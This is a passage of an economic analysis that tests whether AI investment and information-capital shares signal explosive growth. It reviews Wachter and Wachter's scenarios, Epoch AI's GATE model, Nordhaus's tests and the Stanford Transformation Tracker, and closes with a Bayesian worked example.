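Only the moderate scenario comes from the investment data. The other two depend on how many more booms arrive and how large they are, both of which Wachter and Wachter assume. They set the chance of another boom each year at 50% because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they note that forecasts of human-level AI differ widely. With a 10% chance, the three outcomes would be the same, but the moderate one would have a probability of 81% and the singularity 1%. If each boom multiplied productivity by 2.2 instead of 2.7, and AI capital depreciated by 15% a year, AI's share of output in the singularity scenario would be about 31%.

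The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 to 58 percentage points of added growth by 2030, with AI at 8% to 39% of the economy. This matches the detailed results and the conclusion, but the introduction puts the singularity scenario at about 40 points. The 2030 date is also a little early, because the 58 points assume that firms have finished adding capital after every boom, while elsewhere in the paper they close only a third of the gap each year. Since the last boom arrives in 2030, the economy would reach that level some years later.

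Even in the singularity scenario, average growth falls short of explosive growth. The paper lists the scenario's contribution as 8.3% a year, which is the total of 58.2% divided by seven years. With compounding, the contribution is 6.8% a year. Ordinary growth would bring the total to about 9% a year, less than half of Nordhaus's 20% threshold.

The abstract also gives a long-term growth rate of about 7% a year, which has a separate and weaker basis. Wachter and Wachter subtract the stock market's dividend yield of about 1% from an assumed required return of 8%, and treat the result as the long-run growth rate of the AI sector. This attributes the expected growth of every listed company to AI. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends, so even the combined growth of all companies should be below 7%.

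AI's share of capital rises in every scenario, which matches the Stanford claim. But Wachter and Wachter allow productivity to rise only in the AI sector, so, like Nordhaus, they assume that growth comes from that sector.

### How much a planner would invest

Epoch AI's GATE model works in the opposite direction, from what AI could do to how much people should invest in it. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), spending on chips, data centres and research increases the computing power available for AI, which lets AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, part of which pays for more computing. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, computing, research and ordinary capital to give households the most benefit from consumption over time, taking into account that building quickly costs extra.

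GATE lets ordinary capital accumulate too, so it can show capital shifting toward computing, which Nordhaus's model can't. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reports that the model's planner moves resources out of ordinary capital and into data centres and chip factories before AI produces much of value. Investment in computing can exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level in early 2025. This supports the view that a shift of capital would come before fast growth and could be an early sign of it. However, the model assumes that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment, which removes a major reason to invest in anything besides computing.

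*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that, with the model's default settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and machines that could do all their work would capture much of that, so the model's planner would invest heavily to get them sooner. The five firms spent $381 billion in 2025, about 1.5% of the planner's amount.

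Potlogea and Ho tried two changes to bring the model's investment closer to what firms actually spend. They first made the planner undervalue research, as a company does when others benefit from its discoveries, but this barely changed the model's investment in 2025. Then they added a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. The model's investment still started at around 15% of world output, roughly 40 times what the five firms spent.

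Potlogea and Ho conclude that actual investment may well be too low, which is the opposite of a bubble. They also suggest that investors may fear future regulation or taxes, or doubt that robots will be cheap, and they concede that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. This last explanation deserves the most weight, because GATE's default run has world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI recommends treating the results only as a qualitative description.

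If firms shared the planner's expectations and could capture the gains, they would be trying to spend far more than they do, even if chip shortages held them back. Their actual spending is consistent with a belief that AI will be very profitable, but doesn't require them to expect explosive growth. Some industry leaders predict much larger gains. Wachter and Wachter translate a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year. In their model, reaching that level would take about three more booms after the first.

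### Competition for market position

Firms might spend this much to take customers from each other. Suppose five firms each have a fifth of a market that isn't growing, and each expects to win half of it. Each then expands to two and a half times its current capacity. An economist working backward from their total spending would infer that productivity had risen 2.5-fold, although the market hadn't grown.

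Wachter and Wachter raise this objection themselves, citing Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 work on winner-take-all races. In response, they repeat the calculation for each firm separately, assuming it expects to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

This shows that the result doesn't come from one or two extravagant firms, but it doesn't answer the objection, because in the example the separate calculations also give 2.5 for every firm. Oracle's figure may reflect the same problem, since Oracle, as the smallest of the five firms, has the most to gain from taking market share. Wachter and Wachter accept that if some of the firms fail, less capital will remain in use and GDP will grow less.

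GATE can't settle what firms' investment implies about the growth they expect, because it has a single planner and no competing firms, prices or interest rates. Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, notes that competing firms may overinvest early to strengthen their claim to later monopoly profits. A firm that already dominates its market may instead hold back investment to keep prices high, in which case its spending would understate the productivity gain.

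### A bubble

Managers may be wrong about AI. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method identifies only what managers believe, and that the boom is not yet visible in productivity data. They write that if the boom never arrives, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

They add that a technology can be valuable even if investors build too much of it. The American railway network kept growing until 1916, long after the early building booms. Income per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, but that is only 1.7% a year. As in Britain, a railway boom left useful capital without unusually fast growth.

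The high rents for AI hardware are evidence against a pure bubble, since customers are paying for the machines already in use. But they may pay less once chips are plentiful, and investors keep changing their minds about this. Companies in the Nasdaq share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026 before prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that month, attributes some of the volatility in asset prices to uncertainty over how much AI investment will turn into earnings.

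### Cheap or circular finance

Low interest rates could make firms invest more without any change in what AI can do. A rough calculation with Wachter and Wachter's model suggests that firms would want 22% more AI capital if the required return on it fell from 15% to 10%. To explain the whole 2.7-fold rise, the required return would have to fall to about −4%, meaning that investors would accept a loss.

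Cheap finance in general is a poor explanation for the boom in AI investment, because borrowing has become more expensive. The Bank of England reports that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and says that AI's demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide.

How companies finance this investment is a more serious problem for the inference. The Bank describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that uses the money to rent the cloud company's servers. The cloud company records $10 billion of revenue, which seems to justify buying more servers, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

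The Bank estimates, according to Morningstar, that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That equals about 40% of the five firms' forecast capital spending. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. They often support separate companies that build data centres through leases and guarantees, which make the eventual liabilities hard to assess. Managers have a strong reason to be careful when they spend the firm's own profits, so high spending is weaker evidence that anyone has judged the returns correctly when lenders bear part of the risk and can't see all of it.

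Some of the forecast spending also depends on customers that rely on investors' money. Wachter and Wachter base their $285 billion estimate for Amazon in 2027 partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's AI chips. Both companies have raised large sums from investors to pay for computing. Amazon's spending therefore depends partly on how long investors keep funding these companies, as well as on what Amazon's managers think AI can do.

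## How well capital shares can test for an economic transformation

Companies' spending shows, at best, what their managers expect. To find out whether the economy itself is changing, Nordhaus and later the Stanford Digital Economy Lab listed signs to look for in official statistics.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

In 2015 Nordhaus proposed seven tests, one based on what households buy and six on how firms produce. He hoped they would serve as a "running scoreboard" and applied them to American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014.

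| Sign of approaching explosive growth | American record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Households spend more on goods that get cheaper | Spending moved slightly the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No acceleration; average of 1.3% a year since 1949 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive; 80% around 2100 |
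| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Grew slightly slower than output | Negative |
| Information capital's share of the capital stock rises toward 100% | Up since 1960 | Positive; 80% more than 100 years away |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

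For the information-capital test, he projected the share forward at its 1960 to 2012 growth rate and found that it would not reach 80% within a century. If information capital means hardware and software, the share grew by 2.1% a year over that period and would take about another 130 years to reach 80%.

The projected date depends heavily on which years are used. The combined share hardly changed between 1990 and 2012, so extrapolating from those years alone would put the date thousands of years away. Computers alone rose from 3.3% of business equipment in 2022 to roughly 5% by mid-2026, and at that rate of growth the same method has them reaching 80% in about 23 years. Nordhaus himself called this kind of projection "clearly a primitive exercise". The method also assumes that the share will keep growing at its past rate, so it can't detect an acceleration until one has started.

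In an online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objects that the tests use a small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model. The commenter still takes slow growth seriously as evidence, because periods of acceleration tend to cluster, and guesses that the current stagnation delays any takeoff by at least 20 to 40 years. That seems a fair use of the tests, which give a reason to expect a later date but can't rule out an early one.

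In his 2021 article, Nordhaus dropped the tests of wages and capital-goods prices and added tests of whether capital easily replaces labour and whether official statistics miss productivity growth. He still concluded that the singularity was not near. The share test probably didn't use new data. The capital-stock file in Nordhaus (2021), *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, dates from June 2014, while two productivity files date from August and September 2019.

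### An income threshold for a stock share

The 80% threshold is the share of income at which growth took off in Nordhaus's simulation, but he applied it to information capital's share of the capital stock. His model can't be used to derive a threshold for the stock, because information capital is the only kind of capital in it.

Computers' share of the capital stock can differ a lot from their share of national income. In the earlier example, $100 worth of computers had to earn $47 a year and $100 worth of buildings only $8. Suppose computers earn 80% of national income at those rates, buildings earn 10% and labour earns 10%. The computers are then worth 80 ÷ 0.47, or 170% of a year's national income, and the buildings 10 ÷ 0.08, or 125%, so computers make up 58% of the capital stock. Explosive growth would probably also raise the return that investors require. If it rose from 7% to 30%,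 computers would make up 78% of the stock, close to their 80% share of income.

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 58% brings the extrapolated date forward by only about 15 years, so Nordhaus's main result still holds. The mix-up matters more to anyone using the threshold as a warning, because growth could explode before computers reached 80% of the capital stock. Even as an income share, 80% applies only to a simulation in which computers improve by 10% a year. If they improve by 30% a year, the share required by the growth equation is only 40%.

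### How the Stanford tracker works

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, called the Takeoff Tracker until summer 2026, checks whether each of twelve series is unusually high compared with its own recent past, rather than whether it has reached a distant threshold. Three of the twelve are the information-capital shares.

The method has five steps.

1. Convert each share into log odds, which are ln(share ÷ (1 − share)). A share has to stay between 0% and 100%, but its log odds can take any value. A share of 50% has log odds of 0, a share of 5% about −2.9 and a share of 95% about +2.9.
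2. Fit a straight trend to the data from the start of the sample, typically 1997, to 2019. The model allows departures from the trend to persist, so a boom that lifts a share one year still lifts it somewhat the next.
3. Use the fitted model to generate many artificial histories of the same period, and fit the model again to each one. The results differ from one history to the next, which gives a measure of how uncertain the original fit is.
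4. For each refitted model, simulate the years after 2019, with the trend held flat at its 2010 value.
5. Compare a one-year average of the actual data with the range of simulated values. At or below the 20th percentile, the tracker labels the reading "contradictory evidence". From there to the 80th percentile it is "neutral", from the 80th to the 95th "mild", and from the 95th up "strong".

Log odds suit this theory. Under Nordhaus's rule for how shares change, the ratio of computing's share to the remaining share grows at a constant rate if the elasticity is constant and prices fall at a constant rate. The log odds therefore follow a straight line, which is the kind of trend the Stanford group fits. Nordhaus's extrapolation instead assumed constant growth in the share itself, which would eventually push it past 100%. In log odds, the 1960–2012 trend in hardware and software reaches 80%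 after about 200 years, compared with 130 in his extrapolation.

These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Label | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Hardware as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; real interest rates; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; labour productivity growth; total factor productivity growth; energy consumption growth; capital's share of the cost of electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
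| Contradictory | None |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that hardware's share of equipment fell from 2000 until 2015 and has since recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s. The lab says explosive growth "will" raise this share, but rates its reading only "mild". Software and R&D is the only one of the three information-capital shares with a "strong" reading, and the lab says only that explosive growth "could" increase it. Overall, the lab finds no decisive evidence of transformation.

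### The sample and the 2010 baseline

Holding the trend flat at its 2010 value is the most consequential choice in the method. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab justifies it by arguing that a previously falling indicator should have to recover before it counts as evidence, and that a continued rise should also count.

The second reason makes it easy for anything with an old upward trend to count as "strong evidence". Suppose a share was 10% in 2010, its log odds have risen by 0.02 a year since 1997, and the simulated log odds have a standard deviation of 0.15. By 2026 the log odds are 0.32 above the 2010 value, which puts the share at 13.3%. That is higher than about 98% of the simulated values, so it counts as strong evidence even though the trend has not changed since 1997. If the simulation had extended the trend, the same share would be in the middle of the simulated range.

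Both of the tracker's "strong" readings seem to be of this kind, since the group notes that each share is continuing its historical upward trend. A trend that began long before modern AI may still matter in Nordhaus's theory, which is about computing in general, but it isn't a sign that AI has changed anything.

The flat baseline makes the test stricter for the hardware share. The fitted trend for 1997–2019 presumably slopes down, because the sample begins near the top of the dot-com boom. Extending that trend to 2026 would lower the benchmark and make the latest share look more unusual. Because it starts in 1997, the sample also includes a period when the share was about as high as it is now, and ordinary growth followed.

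The stock data are annual, so each of the three information-capital shares has only about 23 observations between 1997 and 2019, which is very few for judging how long a boom normally lasts. If 80% of a departure from trend carries over to the next year, a share's typical distance from trend is 1.7 times the size of a typical yearly shock. If 95% carries over, it is 3.2 times. A reading at the 95th percentile in the first case would be at about the 80th in the second, so "strong" evidence would barely qualify as "mild". The artificial histories in step 3 account for some of this uncertainty, but they come from a model fitted to the same short sample.

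The percentiles measure how unusual a value is by the standards of two ordinary decades, not the probability of a transformation. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about a fifth of readings, or two or three out of twelve, would be "mild" or "strong". In July, six were. If the twelve indicators were unrelated, this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but several of them overlap or had been rising for years. A reading's label can also change with little new information. Real interest rates went from "neutral" in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June version to "mild" in July, but the accompanying note stayed the same.

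### False alarms and missed signals

The hardware share may rise for reasons unrelated to a transformation, and it may not rise when one begins. The table gives the estimated size of several distortions in mid-2026. The estimates assume that American business equipment is worth $9.8 trillion, that a quarter of this is information processing equipment, and that computers account for $490 billion.

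| Distortion | Change in the hardware share, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Computers cost 10% more | +0.4 |
| The accounts assume computers lose 30% of their value a year, not 40%, from 2023 on | +0.8 |
| A third of the price of computers is temporary profit for chip makers | +1.3 |
| The newest data are for the end of 2024 | −1.3 |
| Firms install an extra $93 billion of chip-making machines | −0.2 |

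Some of these distortions are as large as the change in computing's share over a decade of slow movement toward explosive growth. Among the earlier projections in which that share rises, the slowest shows a gain of about one percentage point in ten years. The fastest shows a gain of about 40 points, far more than any distortion in the table.

Expensive chips raise computing equipment's share of the capital stock because firms pay more for new machines and because the current-cost measure values older machines at the higher prices too. The one-third profit share in the table is invented, but the high rents on AI hardware make large temporary profits plausible.

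Assuming longer lives for servers would raise the share even if no one bought more machines. When a company extends the assumed life of its servers, its reported profits rise immediately, but the official capital stock doesn't directly change, because BEA applies its own depreciation rates. The share would be distorted if BEA changed those rates, or if servers wore out faster than BEA assumes.

A bubble is harder to detect than either of these, because the machines are real and only the earnings expected from them are wrong. By 2012, the ratio of computer spending to business equipment spending had lost about four fifths of its gain from the 1990s.

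Computing's share of the capital stock might not reveal a transformation, most likely because falling prices could let firms buy far more computing without spending more on it, as they did after 2000. The short life of computers also lowers their share of the stock, and the measure excludes hardware outside the United States.

BEA publishes the capital stock once a year, so the tracker's July 2026 readings presumably used figures for the end of 2024. Updating the web page monthly doesn't shorten this delay. If computers lose 40% of their value a year, the stock of computers was worth about $320 billion at the end of 2024, compared with $490 billion by mid-2026. The "mild" reading therefore leaves out most of the boom, and later data could change it to "strong" even if firms bought no more computers.

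### Whether shares escape measurement error

Nordhaus preferred the two share tests partly because errors in price indexes matter less for them than for measures of productivity. This advantage is only partial for the capital stock.

Suppose computers lose 50% of their value a year, but the price index misses some of the improvement and the accounts record only 40%. If firms buy $50 billion worth this year and spending grows by 5% a year, the true stock is 50 ÷ 0.55, or $91 billion. The recorded stock is 50 ÷ 0.45, or $111 billion, which is 22% too high. Because the error stays at 22%, it raises computers' measured share of capital but doesn't change the trend. A measure of the quantity of computing with the same flaw would become less accurate every year. The error would distort the share's trend only if the flaw in the price index changed, as it may have done when official computer prices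 stopped falling after 2012.

Productivity statistics may also be less reliable than Nordhaus thought. He estimated that households' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP, and assumed that the statistics missed at most 10 percentage points of productivity growth a year in those products. He wrote that this would hide 0.025 points of growth in the whole economy, but 2.5% of 10 is 0.25, ten times as much. An error of that size could not hide explosive growth, but it could hide a modest acceleration, which strengthens his case for looking at shares.

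Nordhaus's defence of the share tests addresses only mistakes by statisticians. Scarcity and overinvestment, currently the most important causes of false alarms, would produce them even if the data were flawless.

### Comparison with other indicators

Productivity is closer to what the theory predicts, because a transformation would have to raise output per hour. But a change in productivity growth can take years to detect. If growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, a permanent rise of one point takes roughly nine years to stand out, while a jump to 10% would be obvious in the first year. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, wrote of a "productivity revival" in early 2026 but cautioned that only several more periods of growth could confirm it, according to Fortune (2026). His lab rated productivity growth neutral on its tracker that July.

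Comparing industries could give an earlier answer. Soto and colleagues group industries by how much of their work AI can do. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but each group's trend has stayed much the same over time. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence of a transformation than a rise in the hardware share, because it would show what firms gain from the hardware.

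Real interest rates may move sooner than any of these. Markets set them every day, and people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so they demand a higher return. But heavy government borrowing also raises rates, as does borrowing by companies to invest in a bubble. The baseline matters too, because rates around 2010 were low after the financial crisis.

The most distinctive indicator is capital's share of the cost of electronics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows each dollar spent on electronics down the supply chain and adds up what goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Suppose the assembler of a $1,000 server pays $300 in wages, keeps $100 as capital income and spends $600 on parts, and the makers of the parts pay $200 in wages and keep $400. Capital receives $500 in total, so its share is 50%. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid labour,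 the loop that drives growth in Nordhaus's model.

A rush to buy servers doesn't raise this share unless it also raises profit margins, so the indicator can help distinguish a spending boom from automation. In July 2026 the share was flat or falling slightly. This is weak evidence against a transformation already under way, because the tracker uses American data and factories in Asia make most of the chips and servers. The indicator would also give a false alarm if chip makers' profits rose while their employment stayed the same.

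Electricity generation is a physical quantity, so expensive chips can't inflate it. Its growth rate was slightly above normal in July. More efficient chips could let computing grow with little or no increase in generation, and air conditioning or electric cars could raise generation regardless of AI.

### How far a rising share should move a forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how much a rising share should change someone's mind. Before looking at the data, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI-driven transformation is starting. She thinks the hardware share would rise over the next five years with a 90% chance if it is, and with a 50% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule,

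probability after a rise = (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 17%

In 1,000 such cases, 100 would be transformations, and the share would rise in 90 of them. It would also rise in 450 of the other 900, so only 90 of the 540 rises would occur in transformations. The share would not rise in 460 cases, and only 10 of those would be transformations. If the share doesn't rise, she should lower her estimate of the probability of a transformation to about 2%.

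A rise in capital shares less than doubles the probability of an economic transformation, while no rise cuts it to about a fifth. These figures depend on how often the shares rise without a transformation and how often a transformation occurs without a rise.

| Chance of a rise with a transformation | Chance of a rise without one | Probability after a rise | Probability after no rise |
|---|---|---|---|
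| 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 99% | 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 50% | 13% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 33% | 1% |

The second row nearly assumes that explosive growth requires a shift toward computing. Under this assumption, a rising share is about as informative as before, but a flat share is nearly conclusive evidence against a transformation. The third row allows for falling prices or late data to hide a transformation, so a flat share is much weaker evidence. Given how fast AI costs are falling, 70% seems more reasonable than 99%. The last row shows how much it helps to rule out false alarms, for example by checking that the share rose while computers were getting cheaper.

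The tracker's three information-capital shares shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence, because the same boom can raise all three. If the forecaster treated them as independent and gave each the odds in the first row, three rises would lift her estimate from 10% to 39%. But if the shares always rose together, the second and third rises would add no information, and her estimate should be 17%, the same as after one rise.

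A larger rise in hardware's share would be stronger evidence of a transformation. The share has been near its present level before, so its return there is not very surprising in an ordinary economy. But suppose computers came to make up half of all business equipment, and the forecaster had given this a 60% chance with a transformation and a 1% chance without one. Her estimated probability of a transformation would then rise from 10% to 87%.
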